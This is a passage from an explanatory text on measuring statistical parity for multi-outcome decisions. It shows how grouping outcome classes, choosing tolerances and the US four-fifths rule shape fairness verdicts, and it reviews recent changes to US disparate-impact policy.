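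Foulds and colleagues designed differential fairness for groups that combine several characteristics, such as Black women, and these groups are often small. They contrast it with an earlier measure by Kearns and colleagues, which multiplies each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. In their example, 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority receive the favourable outcome. If the minority makes up half the population, its weighted gap is 0.175. If it makes up 1%, its weighted gap is about 0.007, although its members fare just as badly. Differential fairness gives ln 8, or 2.08, in both cases.

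Kearns and colleagues used the weights because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. This problem is especially severe for ratios. If a tool refers 10 of 1,000 people in one group and 1 of 1,000 in another, the ratio is 10. One more referral in the second group would cut it to 5, and one fewer would make it infinite. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) also notes that data become scarce for differential fairness when the groups combine many characteristics.

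A ratio to the overall rate avoids the infinite scores. Alghamdi, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Adult and COMPAS*, require that for every group and every outcome

|P(outcome | group) / P(outcome) − 1| ≤ α

where α is the tolerance. A group that never receives an outcome then has a deviation of 1, or 100%. Under Tool 1, 16% of all applicants get a permanent place but only 10% of group B, which is 37.5% below the overall rate. Under Tool 2 the figures are 14% and 5%, a shortfall of 64%. These are the largest deviations for each tool, so Tool 1 is again the fairer one.

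Like any comparison with the overall rate, this one depends on the sizes of the groups. In the fraud example, the groups are equally large and both their rates are 82% away from the overall rate. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants and the tool kept the same rate for each group, the overall rate would be 0.19% and group B's rate would be 426% above it.

Ratios have a limitation too, since they don't show how many people a disparity affects. If 90% of one group and 60% of another get a permanent place, the ratio is only 1.5, but the gap is 30 people in every 100. If 0.1% of one group and 0.01% of another receive a letter in the wrong language, the ratio is 10, but the gap is only 9 people in every 10,000. An auditor who reports the gap and the ratio for each outcome can see both kinds of disparity, but no longer has a single score.

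### Ordered outcomes

In many decisions with more than two outcomes, the outcomes have a natural order, as in Alghamdi and colleagues' examples of school grades and disease severity. They also note that COMPAS, a tool US courts use to assess defendants, gives a score from 1 to 10, although studies of its fairness usually reduce the score to two classes. All the measures described above ignore order, so they treat a gap between an A and a B the same as one between an A and a fail.

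One way to use the order is to compare cumulative shares, meaning the share of each group that receives a given outcome or a worse one.

| | Refusal | Waiting list or worse | Temporary place or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, both tools | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Group B, Tool 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Group B, Tool 2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

The largest cumulative gap, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is 0.20 for Tool 1, at the waiting list, and 0.15 for Tool 2, at all three levels. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) gives it as the usual measure of statistical parity for numerical predictions, such as a salary or a credit limit. Individual class gaps are of little use for such predictions because hardly any two people receive exactly the same number.

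Comparing averages is simpler but can miss large differences between groups. According to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), most earlier work measures violations of parity by the difference or ratio of the groups' average predictions. Suppose a tool splits group A evenly between the waiting list and temporary places, and group B evenly between refusals and permanent places. If the outcomes are ranked 1 to 4, both groups have an average rank of 2.5, even though they have no outcomes in common and the largest cumulative gap is 0.50.

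In one experiment, the ranking of methods also depended on whether they were compared by average or cumulative gaps. Shi and colleagues tested ways of removing information about sex from census data before a model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Men's and women's average predicted scores differed by 3.8 percentage points with their own method and by 5.2 points with another method, RLACE. But the largest cumulative gap in those scores was smaller with RLACE, at 7.5 points compared with 10.5 for their method.

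The largest cumulative gap uses the order of the outcomes but not the distance between them. The average shift in rank uses both. It is a case of the Wasserstein distance, which *Retiring ΔDP* (2023) describes as a transport problem of finding the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, counting both how many people move and how far. For ranks, distance is the number of steps. Under Tool 2, 15% of group B would have to move three steps, from refusal to a permanent place, for the group to match group A, so the average shift is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. Under Tool 1, 10% would have to move two steps from refusal to a temporary place, and another 10% two steps from the waiting list to a permanent place, so the average shift is 0.10 × 2 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.40. Adding up the absolute cumulative gaps gives the same results.

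The average shift takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose Tool 2's gap of 0.15 were between refusals and the waiting list instead of between refusals and permanent places. The average shift would fall from 0.45 to 0.15, because group B would be only one step behind, but the largest class gap, the mean, the total variation distance and the largest cumulative gap would stay the same. With two outcomes there is only one possible step, and *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) proves that its version of the measure is then equivalent to the ordinary parity gap.

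Counting steps assumes that they are all equally important, so that moving from refusal to the waiting list matters as much as moving from a temporary place to a permanent one. An auditor can drop this assumption by giving the outcomes values. As before, let a refusal be worth 0, the waiting list w, a temporary place t and a permanent place 1. Multiplying each cumulative gap by the value of the step it concerns gives

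Tool 1: 0.10w + 0.20(t − w) + 0.10(1 − t) = 0.10 + 0.10(t − w)
Tool 2: 0.15w + 0.15(t − w) + 0.15(1 − t) = 0.15

Tool 2 is fairer when t − w is greater than 0.5. Group A's rates are the same under both tools, so this is also when Tool 2 gives group B a higher average value than the other tool does. A weighted shift can therefore reflect what the outcomes are worth to applicants, which the largest class gap cannot. But someone has to supply the values, and people may disagree about them.

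These measures are arbitrary when the outcomes have no real order. If an auditor listed Tool 1's outcomes in the order refusal, temporary place, waiting list and permanent place, its largest cumulative gap would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 and its average shift from 0.40 to 0.20. For jobs in different departments or diagnoses of unrelated diseases, no order is better than another, so an auditor should use a measure that ignores order.

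### What researchers use

There is no standard way to combine the gaps. Han and colleagues surveyed fairness research on language processing and split the calculation into first combining the groups within each class, then combining the classes. They list nine methods for the first step, including the largest difference, the variance and the smallest ratio. For the second step they list three: the mean, the root mean square, and using one favourable class alone. They list the maximum only for combining groups. Dentcheva and Tian report that some researchers take the largest difference between groups and average it over the classes, while others average at both steps.

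Two papers that report a "demographic parity gap" of 0.08 may therefore describe very different systems. Han and colleagues recommend that researchers state the size of each group and class, whether they compare differences or ratios, and how and why they combine the gaps over groups and over classes. In their experiments, which concern error rates rather than outcome rates, they sum the gaps over groups and take the root mean square over classes to give more weight to the less fair classes.

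Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. That leaves the choice to the companies that provide the systems, to standards bodies and to the interpretation of anti-discrimination law. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results could pick the one that makes its tool look best.

A recent proposal by Sheng and colleagues keeps the maximum over classes but replaces the largest difference between groups with an inequality measure such as the Gini index, which economists apply to incomes. For two groups with rates a and b, the index is |a − b| / (2(a + b)). It depends only on the ratio of the rates, so it detects disparities in rare outcomes. The score is 0.17 for Tool 1 and 0.30 for Tool 2. For the fraud referrals it is 0.41, close to the maximum of 0.50 for two groups. Unlike the log-ratio, the index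 stays finite when one of the rates is zero.

With three or more groups, the Gini index also depends on the rates of the groups in the middle. Under Tool 2, permanent places went to 20% of group A, 5% of group B and 10% of group C. If group C's rate fell to 5% as well, the largest difference between groups would remain 0.15, but the Gini index would rise from 0.29 to 0.33. However, the index's maximum depends on the number of groups, from 0.50 for two to 0.90 for ten, so the same limit is not equally strict for both.

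Dentcheva and Tian depart further from the largest class gap by adding a penalty during training instead of limiting any gap. Their method uses coherent risk measures, which come from finance and assess how bad losses could be rather than only their average. In one version, training minimises the groups' average risk of misclassification plus a penalty for groups whose risk is above that average. Suppose the risk is the error rate, which is 10% for the 600 people in group A and 20% for the 400 in group B. The average is 14%. Group B is 6 points above it and makes up 40% of the people, so the penalty is 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024, multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

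Minimising such a risk is equivalent to minimising the worst average loss over a range of possible data distributions. Dentcheva and Tian value this property because real data are often scarce or corrupted. But the method needs true labels and compares errors, so it is closer to separation than to statistical parity. It would not penalise a model that placed every applicant in the correct class, even if the model's class gaps were as large as those of Tool 2.

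## How merging or splitting outcome classes changes the verdict

All these measures depend on a chosen list of outcomes. The housing office records four outcomes, but its annual report might count temporary and permanent places together as "housed", without changing any applicant's result. Under Tool 1, 40% of group A and 20% of group B are housed, so the largest class gap rises from 0.10 to 0.20. Under Tool 2, the shares are 40% and 25%, and the largest gap stays at 0.15. Merging the two outcomes therefore changes the fairer tool from Tool 1 to Tool 2.

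The office could group the outcomes in other ways too.

| List of outcomes | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, waiting list, temporary place, permanent place | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Refusal, waiting list, housed | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Housed, not housed | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Refused, not refused | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| File closed, file open | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the office closes the file of anyone it refuses or gives a permanent place, and keeps everyone else's file open. Under either tool, it closes the files of exactly half of each group. Both tools therefore satisfy exact parity on this list, although group A gets permanent places at two or four times group B's rate, depending on the tool.

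There are 14 ways to group four outcomes into two or more classes. Tool 1 has the lower score in seven of these groupings and Tool 2 in six, and they tie when the classes are open and closed files. Some groupings are absurd, such as one that puts refusals and temporary places together. But even if the office merges only neighbouring outcomes on the scale from refusal to permanent place, Tool 1 is fairer in four groupings and Tool 2 in three.

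### Why a merger can raise the largest gap

A group's rate for a merged class is the sum of its rates for the original classes. The gap for the merged class is therefore the sum of the signed gaps:

gap for classes i and j together = dᵢ + dⱼ

Merging two classes adds their signed gaps, so gaps with opposite signs offset each other. For the merged class "housed", Tool 1's gaps add up to 0.20, while Tool 2's gap stays at 0.15 because Tool 2 has no gap for temporary places. Merging two classes can at most double the largest gap.

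Merging two classes never raises the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute gaps, because |dᵢ + dⱼ| is at most |dᵢ| + |dⱼ|. The distance stays the same if the two gaps have the same sign. If they have opposite signs, it falls by the smaller gap's absolute value. On the list of open and closed files, two pairs of Tool 1's gaps cancel. Each pair lowers the distance by 0.10, so it falls from 0.20 to zero.

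The largest class gap that any merger can produce is the total variation distance for the original list, since the gap can't exceed that distance. Merging the outcomes for which group A has the higher rate into one class, and all the others into a second, always reaches this limit. Dwork and colleagues use this grouping to prove that the worst possible bias of a system with many outcomes is no greater than that of a system with two.

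Merging classes matters when one organisation sorts people and another acts on the result. Dwork and colleagues describe an advertising network that assigned visitors to a website to one of 66 market segments, such as "White Picket Fences". The bank Capital One then used the segment to decide which credit card to show them. Suppose group A's share was 0.02 higher than group B's in 33 segments and 0.02 lower in the other 33, so that the largest class gap was 0.02. A bank that showed its best card to the first 33 segments would show it to group A at a rate 66 percentage points higher than to group B. If the network had instead limited the total variation distance to 0.02, no assignment of cards to segments could produce a gap above 0.02. Dwork and colleagues point out that their own condition, which concerns individuals rather than groups, also still holds after any relabelling of the outcomes,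 even a random one.

With the total variation distance, the ranking of tools still depends on the list of outcomes. If the office distinguishes only between permanent places and everything else, the distance is 0.10 for Tool 1 and 0.15 for Tool 2, the reverse of their order on the full list. The largest log-ratio also cannot rise in a merger, because the ratio of two sums lies between the ratios of their parts. But counting temporary and permanent places together lowers it from 1.39 to 0.47 for Tool 2 and leaves it at 0.69 for Tool 1, which again reverses their order.

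### Splitting classes

Suppose a lender accepts 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 0.20. It then divides the accepted applicants into ten price tiers, each with 6% of group A and 4% of group B. The gap in each tier is 0.02, but the largest class gap is still 0.20 because the refusal rates are still 40% and 60%. If the lender also records ten reasons for refusal, and each group's refusals are spread evenly over them, there are 20 outcomes with a gap of 0.02 each. The lender now passes at a tolerance of 0.05, although it refuses the same people as before. The total variation distance is 0.20 for all three lists of outcomes.

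Splitting classes lowers the gaps even when the new classes are meaningless. If the housing office assigns each case at random to one of five caseworkers and counts outcomes separately for each caseworker, such as "refused by caseworker 3", every rate falls to a fifth of its value, and so does every gap. Tool 2's score drops from 0.15 to 0.03. With enough random labels, any classifier becomes ε-fair at any tolerance above zero.

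Splitting a class can also raise the score by separating gaps that had cancelled. The bank's approval rates, for example, were equal, but there was a gap of 0.30 in premium lines. By contrast, splitting a class never lowers the total variation distance.

Genuine classes can have small gaps for the same arithmetical reason as the caseworker labels. Alabdulmohsin, Schrouff and Koyejo (2022), in *A Reduction to Binary Approach for Debiasing Multiclass Datasets*, use the largest class gap for decisions with many classes. They prefer it to an average because people may want some classes more than others. In an appendix, they note that the average rate per class is 1/K with K classes, so the largest gap usually shrinks as classes are added. In Adult, a widely used data set from a 1994 US census survey that records 16 levels of education, they found that the largest gap between men and women for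 any one level was about 0.05. With 16 classes and a largest gap of 0.05, the total variation distance could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.40, so the largest gap is a poor measure of how different the two distributions are.

### Classes made from cut-offs

Many outcome classes come from dividing a number into ranges. The Adult dataset, for example, labels people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found that this cut-off was unusually high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. About 76% of all earners, 88% of Black people and 89% of women fell below it.

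To test how much the cut-off mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data set from the original census records, which contain exact incomes. They varied the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000 and trained a new model at each value, using a method that combines many small decision trees. The size of the parity violation varied substantially with the cut-off, and achieving parity reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. Each cut-off changed both how the classes were defined and the model that predicted them, so these results combine the two effects.

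The same income cut-off can also divide people differently in different states. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) gives median incomes of $36,000 for California, $45,000 for Connecticut and $31,100 for Utah in newer census data, after the standard filters removed some records. It concludes that researchers need to state both the cut-off and the filters.

An office that uses a single cut-off compares the groups at only one point on the scale. It finds the cumulative gap at that point, and the largest such gap over all possible cut-offs is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) makes the choice of cut-offs an explicit part of the fairness condition. Each group must have the same share of predictions at or below each chosen cut-off, but the groups may differ between cut-offs. If every possible prediction is a cut-off, the condition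 is full statistical parity. With a single cut-off at 50 on a credit score from 0 to 100, the condition can hold even if everyone above 50 scores over 90 in group A and under 60 in group B. This difference would be harmless if the lender only approved or refused loans at that cut-off, but not if it also used the score to set interest rates.

### One class against the rest

The most common merger keeps one outcome as "yes" and combines all the others into "no". This one-versus-rest reduction lets auditors apply software and measures made for yes-or-no decisions. Grazioso and colleagues tested it on two data sets.

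The first data set was Adult, with the three income and education classes. They created these classes because they found few real data sets with more than two classes. Low income with low education covers 39% of people, low income with high education 36%, and high income (more than $50,000) 25%. They removed the income label and the education columns from the model's inputs because these would have revealed the class. The second data set covers university students, of whom 32% dropped out, 18% were still enrolled and 50% graduated. They compared groups by sex and race in Adult, by gender and international status among the students, and by combinations of these attributes.

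For each data set, Grazioso and colleagues divided the records into ten parts, or folds. They trained a random forest on nine folds and tested it on the tenth, repeated this until every fold had been the test set, and averaged the scores. They call the largest class gap of the three-class forest the native score. They compared it with two versions of the one-versus-rest reduction. In one, they merged two of the classes in the three-class forest's predictions. In the other, they merged the classes in the data and then trained a new two-class forest. The results for Adult by sex, including the three class gaps given earlier, were as follows.

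| Class counted as "yes" | Classes merged before training | Classes merged after training | Native score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 0.0236 | 0.0487 | 0.3228 |
| Low income, high education | 0.3449 | 0.3228 | 0.3228 |
| High income | 0.2611 | 0.2741 | 0.3228 |

An auditor who looked only at the class with low income and low education would report a gap of about 0.02 or 0.05 instead of 0.32. Grazioso and colleagues found that one-versus-rest reductions also understated the disparity on several other fairness measures, and in some cases overstated it. They conclude that these reductions are unreliable for audits and that auditors should use native multi-class measures.

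For statistical parity, that conclusion is too broad. If the predictions are fixed and an auditor counts class k as "yes", each group's "yes" rate is its rate for class k, so the one-versus-rest gap is the class gap. The largest of these gaps over all K classes is the native score. The largest entry in the column for merging after training, 0.3228, matches this score. The apparent error of 0.2741 for the first class comes from comparing that class's gap with the largest of the three.

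Grazioso and colleagues recognise that the reduction gives the native score when it isolates the class with the greatest disparity, but they object that nobody knows beforehand which class that is. This is a good reason not to pick a single class. In Adult, the class with low income and high education had the largest gap by sex. When they compared White and non-White people, that class had a gap of only 0.0431, and the largest gap was 0.1455, for high income. However, an auditor who computes every one-versus-rest gap doesn't need to know in advance which class has the largest.

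Merging the classes before training causes a different problem because it produces new models. The gaps of 0.0236, 0.3449 and 0.2611 belong to three separate forests, none of which makes the three-class decision. They also couldn't all come from one three-class decision, because the two smaller gaps would then add up to the largest, and they add up to 0.2847 rather than 0.3449. Separate models can place the same person in two classes or in none, so their gaps can't replace an audit of the three-class model.

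The native score also depends on the choice of classes. Adult originally had two classes, high income and the rest. On the same predictions, the gap is 0.2741 for those two classes and 0.3228 for the three classes that Grazioso and colleagues created by adding an education split. Whether 0.2741 understates the disparity depends on whether that split matters to the people concerned.

In some of the student comparisons, the native score is higher than every one-versus-rest gap. For international status, it is 0.1719, while the largest one-versus-rest gap is 0.1366. The difference comes from averaging over folds, not from the reduction. The native score averages the largest gap from each fold, and the class with the largest gap can vary from fold to fold.

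The criticism is more persuasive for measures that use true labels. Equalized odds, a form of separation, compares the groups' rates of each prediction among people with the same true class. A one-versus-rest reduction merges the true classes as well as the predicted ones, so differences between groups can cancel within "the rest". Among the students, the native score for equalized odds by gender was 0.1488, but the largest one-versus-rest score was 0.1167. Averaging over folds may explain part of the difference, but computing the reduction for every class cannot in general recover the information lost by merging the true classes.

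One-versus-rest can also fail when it is used to correct the gaps rather than measure them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which three people each have a probability for each of three classes.

| | Original | Each class corrected separately | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, group A | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 |
| Person 2, group B | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 | 2/5, 1/5, 2/5 |
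| Person 3, group A | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Largest gap between group averages | 0.75 | 0 | 0.10 |

Correcting each class separately makes the group averages equal, but the first two people's numbers no longer add up to 1. Rescaling them brings back a gap of 0.10. In one of the paper's experiments on artificial data, separate corrections reduced the largest gap in the training labels to less than 0.01, and rescaling then raised it to more than 0.22. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method still corrects one class at a time, but alternates between correcting and rescaling until both conditions hold, which usually takes 50 to 100 rounds.

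### Choosing and reporting the classes

An organisation should fix its list of outcome classes before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it can search for a list that makes its tool look fair. Four outcomes can be grouped into two or more classes in 14 ways, and ten outcomes in 115,974 ways. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes a similar search through many group attributes under a single fairness measure. It classes this search as a form of p-hacking, in which researchers run many statistical tests and report only the convenient ones.

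The list should also reflect what happens to people. A family in a temporary place may soon have to move again, so temporary and permanent places belong in separate classes. Applicants refused for the same reason are in the same position even if different caseworkers handled them, so they belong in one class. The choice is harder when applicants can appeal against one kind of refusal but not another, because they may care about the difference while the office may see both as a refusal. If people disagree about such a distinction, the auditor can keep the classes separate and also report the score with them merged.

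Finally, an auditor should publish the gap for every class with its sign, so that readers who prefer a coarser list can add the gaps of the classes they merge. For Tool 1, merging temporary places (+0.10) and permanent places (+0.10) into "housed" gives a gap of 0.20. Merging the waiting list (−0.10) and temporary places (+0.10) into "neither refused nor permanently housed" gives zero. Without the signs, all four gaps are 0.10, and readers cannot tell which add up and which cancel. With more than two groups, a table of each group's rates serves the same purpose.

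## Choosing the tolerance ε

Even after an office has settled its list of outcomes, the verdict depends on ε, the largest gap it accepts. Anyone who has already seen the scores can therefore choose an ε that gives the result they want. Denis and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They write that the chosen level "has no convincing interpretation" and mention one rule of thumb, the US four-fifths rule, which they describe as tolerating an unfairness of 0.2.

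The value of ε has a plain arithmetical meaning, but that meaning gives no reason to accept 0.05 and reject 0.06. Denis and colleagues note that approximate fairness is popular when strict parity would reduce accuracy too much. But parity tends to reduce accuracy most where the groups' base rates differ most, so an office that chose ε on this basis would set the loosest tolerance where the disparity is largest.

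### What a tolerance permits

At ε = 0.05, the share of people who receive any given outcome may differ between the two groups by up to 5 percentage points. For each outcome, that is up to 20 of the 400 housing applicants in group B, or up to 100,000 people in a group of two million claiming a national benefit.

The tolerance ε limits the gap for each outcome separately, so the total variation distance between two groups can be much larger than ε. This distance is the share of one group whose outcomes would have to change to match the other group's rates. It can reach ε multiplied by half the number of outcomes, with that half rounded down to a whole number. The table shows this maximum at ε = 0.05.

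| Number of outcomes | Largest possible sum of the absolute gaps | People per 1,000 whose outcome would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 0.10 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 1,000 |

In the last row, each group is spread evenly over its own 20 outcomes, and the tool still passes. To keep the total at 50 people per 1,000, an office would need a tolerance of 0.01 with ten outcomes and 0.0025 with 40.

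A tolerance can also be too loose to have any effect, since a class gap cannot exceed the higher of the two rates. If no more than 3% of either group receives an outcome, any gap in that outcome satisfies a tolerance of 0.05.

With many outcomes, ε can be larger than both groups' rates for every class, and then no gap can exceed it. Suppose a tool sorts two groups of equal size into 100 classes, and each class receives 1% of all applicants. A group's rate for a class is then at most 2%, which it reaches when everyone in the class belongs to that group. The largest class gap therefore cannot exceed 0.02, even if no class contains members of both groups. The limit is higher for a smaller group. If group B made up a tenth of the applicants, its rate for a class could be as high as 10%, and a tolerance of 0.05 would rule out some of the most extreme cases. An office can check for this problem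 before adopting a tolerance by comparing ε with the highest rate for each outcome.

### The four-fifths rule

The figure of 0.2 that Denis and colleagues mention comes from employment law. A Californian panel devised the four-fifths rule in 1971. Four federal bodies adopted it in 1978 in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against discrimination at work.

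Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Adverse impact means a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a group. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) gives the example of an employer that hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three rates are 85%, 80% and 75% of the highest, so the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indians. The largest gap in hiring rates is 0.15, so a tolerance of 0.20 would not flag any group.

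The two tests differ because the rule limits a ratio. If a is the highest selection rate and b is another group's rate, the rule requires

b ≥ 0.8a, or equivalently a − b ≤ 0.2a

The permitted gap is therefore a fifth of the highest rate, which equals 0.20 only if one group has a selection rate of 100%. The permitted gap is 0.10 if the highest rate is 50%, and 0.01 if it is 5%. Selection rates that satisfy the rule never differ by more than 0.20, but rates that differ by 0.20 or less often fail it.

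| Selection rates | Gap | Ratio | Tolerance of 0.20 | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.84 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Pass | Fail |
| 0.05 and 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.60 | Pass | Fail |

Both housing tools pass at a tolerance of 0.20, although group B's rate for permanent places is far below four-fifths of group A's. An office that adopted ε = 0.20 to match the US four-fifths rule would be using a much weaker test.

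The rule also depends on which result counts as selection. If the housing office counted everyone it does not refuse as selected, the ratio would be 0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86 for Tool 1, which passes, and 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79 for Tool 2, which narrowly fails. Suppose an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, which satisfies the rule. In 1979, the EEOC and its partner agencies said they would still treat such a practice as having an adverse impact, because Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified and the national figures are statistically reliable. The class gap is 0.06 for both outcomes, so the practice fails at a tolerance of 0.05 and passes at 0.10.

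The agencies also considered decisions with several favourable outcomes, such as when an employer gives all applicants the same test and then assigns the successful ones to different jobs. The groups may pass the test at similar rates, but the employer also has to check each job for adverse impact, because a disparity may arise in the assignment. An auditor who computes the gap for every class would find such a disparity if each job is a separate class and the tolerance is tight enough for the rates involved.

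The agencies called the four-fifths rule a rule of thumb for directing their attention to serious discrepancies and providing a basis for an initial inference. They said it does not mean that the guidelines tolerate up to 20% discrimination. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on very few people.

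### One tolerance or several

A single tolerance is easy to state and allows comparisons between systems with the same outcomes. But applying it to every outcome is a value judgement, because it treats a gap of 0.03 in referrals to fraud investigators as no more important than the same gap in places on a waiting list.

An office can instead set a tolerance for each outcome, so that class k passes if its absolute gap is at most εₖ. Suppose a hospital allows its triage system a gap of up to 0.01 for emergency, 0.02 for urgent and 0.10 for routine. Because the signed gaps add up to zero, the absolute gap for routine cannot exceed the other two absolute gaps combined, so it is at most 0.03 when those two classes pass. In general, a tolerance larger than the sum of all the others has no effect.

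These tolerances can be proportional to the rates. Setting each one to a fifth of the higher group's rate applies the four-fifths rule to every outcome, including unfavourable ones. In the earlier fraud example, the tool referred 0.1% of group A and 1.0% of group B, so the tolerance for referrals would be 0.002 and the gap of 0.009 would exceed it. But tolerances this small are hard to apply to small groups. In a group of 400 people, a single referral changes the rate by 0.0025, which is more than the tolerance.

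Rarity is a poor guide to importance, since a misaddressed letter and a fraud investigation may be equally rare. A consequence-weighted tolerance multiplies each gap by a weight for the seriousness of the outcome before comparing it with ε. If the office gives a fraud investigation a weight of 50 and sets ε at 0.05, the gap of 0.009 becomes 0.45 and the tool fails. Dividing the tolerance for that outcome by 50, to 0.001, has the same effect, so weights are another way of writing class-specific tolerances. They are useful mainly because the office has to explain why it considers one outcome worse than another.

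Another option is to limit the difference in the average value of what each group receives. Suppose the limit is 0.12 on the earlier scale, where a refusal is worth 0 and a permanent place 1. Tool 2 then fails whatever the other two outcomes are worth, and Tool 1 passes only if a temporary place is worth at most 0.2 more than the waiting list. Unlike the other limits, this one would allow a group to have a much higher refusal rate if it also received enough permanent places to compensate, although the people refused would gain nothing from that.

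A single tolerance is probably adequate for a decision with a few common outcomes of similar importance. If an outcome is rare and serious, giving it a separate tolerance is much safer, since the general one may not restrict it at all. Denis and colleagues' method places a separate constraint on each class, so it could allow different tolerances with little change.

### US federal law

As of December 2026, none of the US or EU rules described here sets a limit on the largest class gap. The US federal guidelines and New York City's rule for hiring tools prescribe a ratio of selection rates, but only the federal guidelines set a threshold for it. EU law on indirect discrimination and the EU's AI Act prescribe no metric.

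The US guidelines interpret Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer can violate Title VII without intending to discriminate. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. These requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees and had no significant relation to success in the job. Lawyers call this kind of violation disparate impact.

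A gap in selection rates is only the first step in a disparate-impact case. Under Title VII, as amended in 1991, the complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. Similarly, the federal guidelines treat a procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, usually by showing that it predicts or measures job performance.

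Two Supreme Court cases show why the gap alone is not enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that the cannery workers were mostly non-white and the other employees mostly white. The Court held that they also had to identify the hiring practice that caused the disparity. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did better. The Court ruled that discarding them was itself discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that using them would have made it liable.

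Federal policy turned against disparate impact in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order opens with the principle of equality of opportunity, "not equal outcomes", as reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). It directed all agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). It also directed the Attorney General to repeal or amend the disparate-impact regulations under Title VI, which covers racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Justice Department rescinded parts of its own Title VI regulations in December 2025.

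Other agencies followed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes the EEOC's decision to stop investigations based on disparate impact, and Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports a similar decision by the Federal Trade Commission.

On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and declared the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that liability for effects alone pressures employers to make decisions by race. In the office's view, almost every employment practice has some adverse impact on some protected group, so employers can avoid liability only by watching the racial balance of their results. The office objects to the duty to validate selection procedures and to the EEOC's encouragement of affirmative action. It would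 require an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. But it still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the doctrine as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that AI screening tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. The legal test for any such tool is whether it measures what the job requires. Her argument concerns a tool's justification as well as its outcome rates, so it does not require treating every gap as unfair. The Justice Department's objection is stronger against a fixed numerical limit that an employer must meet whatever the reason for the gap.

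Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the legal opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The guidelines were still in effect when the opinion appeared, but agencies have begun to withdraw them. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from the federal government's personnel rules on 31 July 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis.

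Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the final rule is planned for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. There was no sign of a final rule by the end of November, so the four-fifths rule appeared to be still in force at the start of December, although the EEOC, which did the most to establish it, no longer wants it. The EEOC has stated that its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in mid-June.

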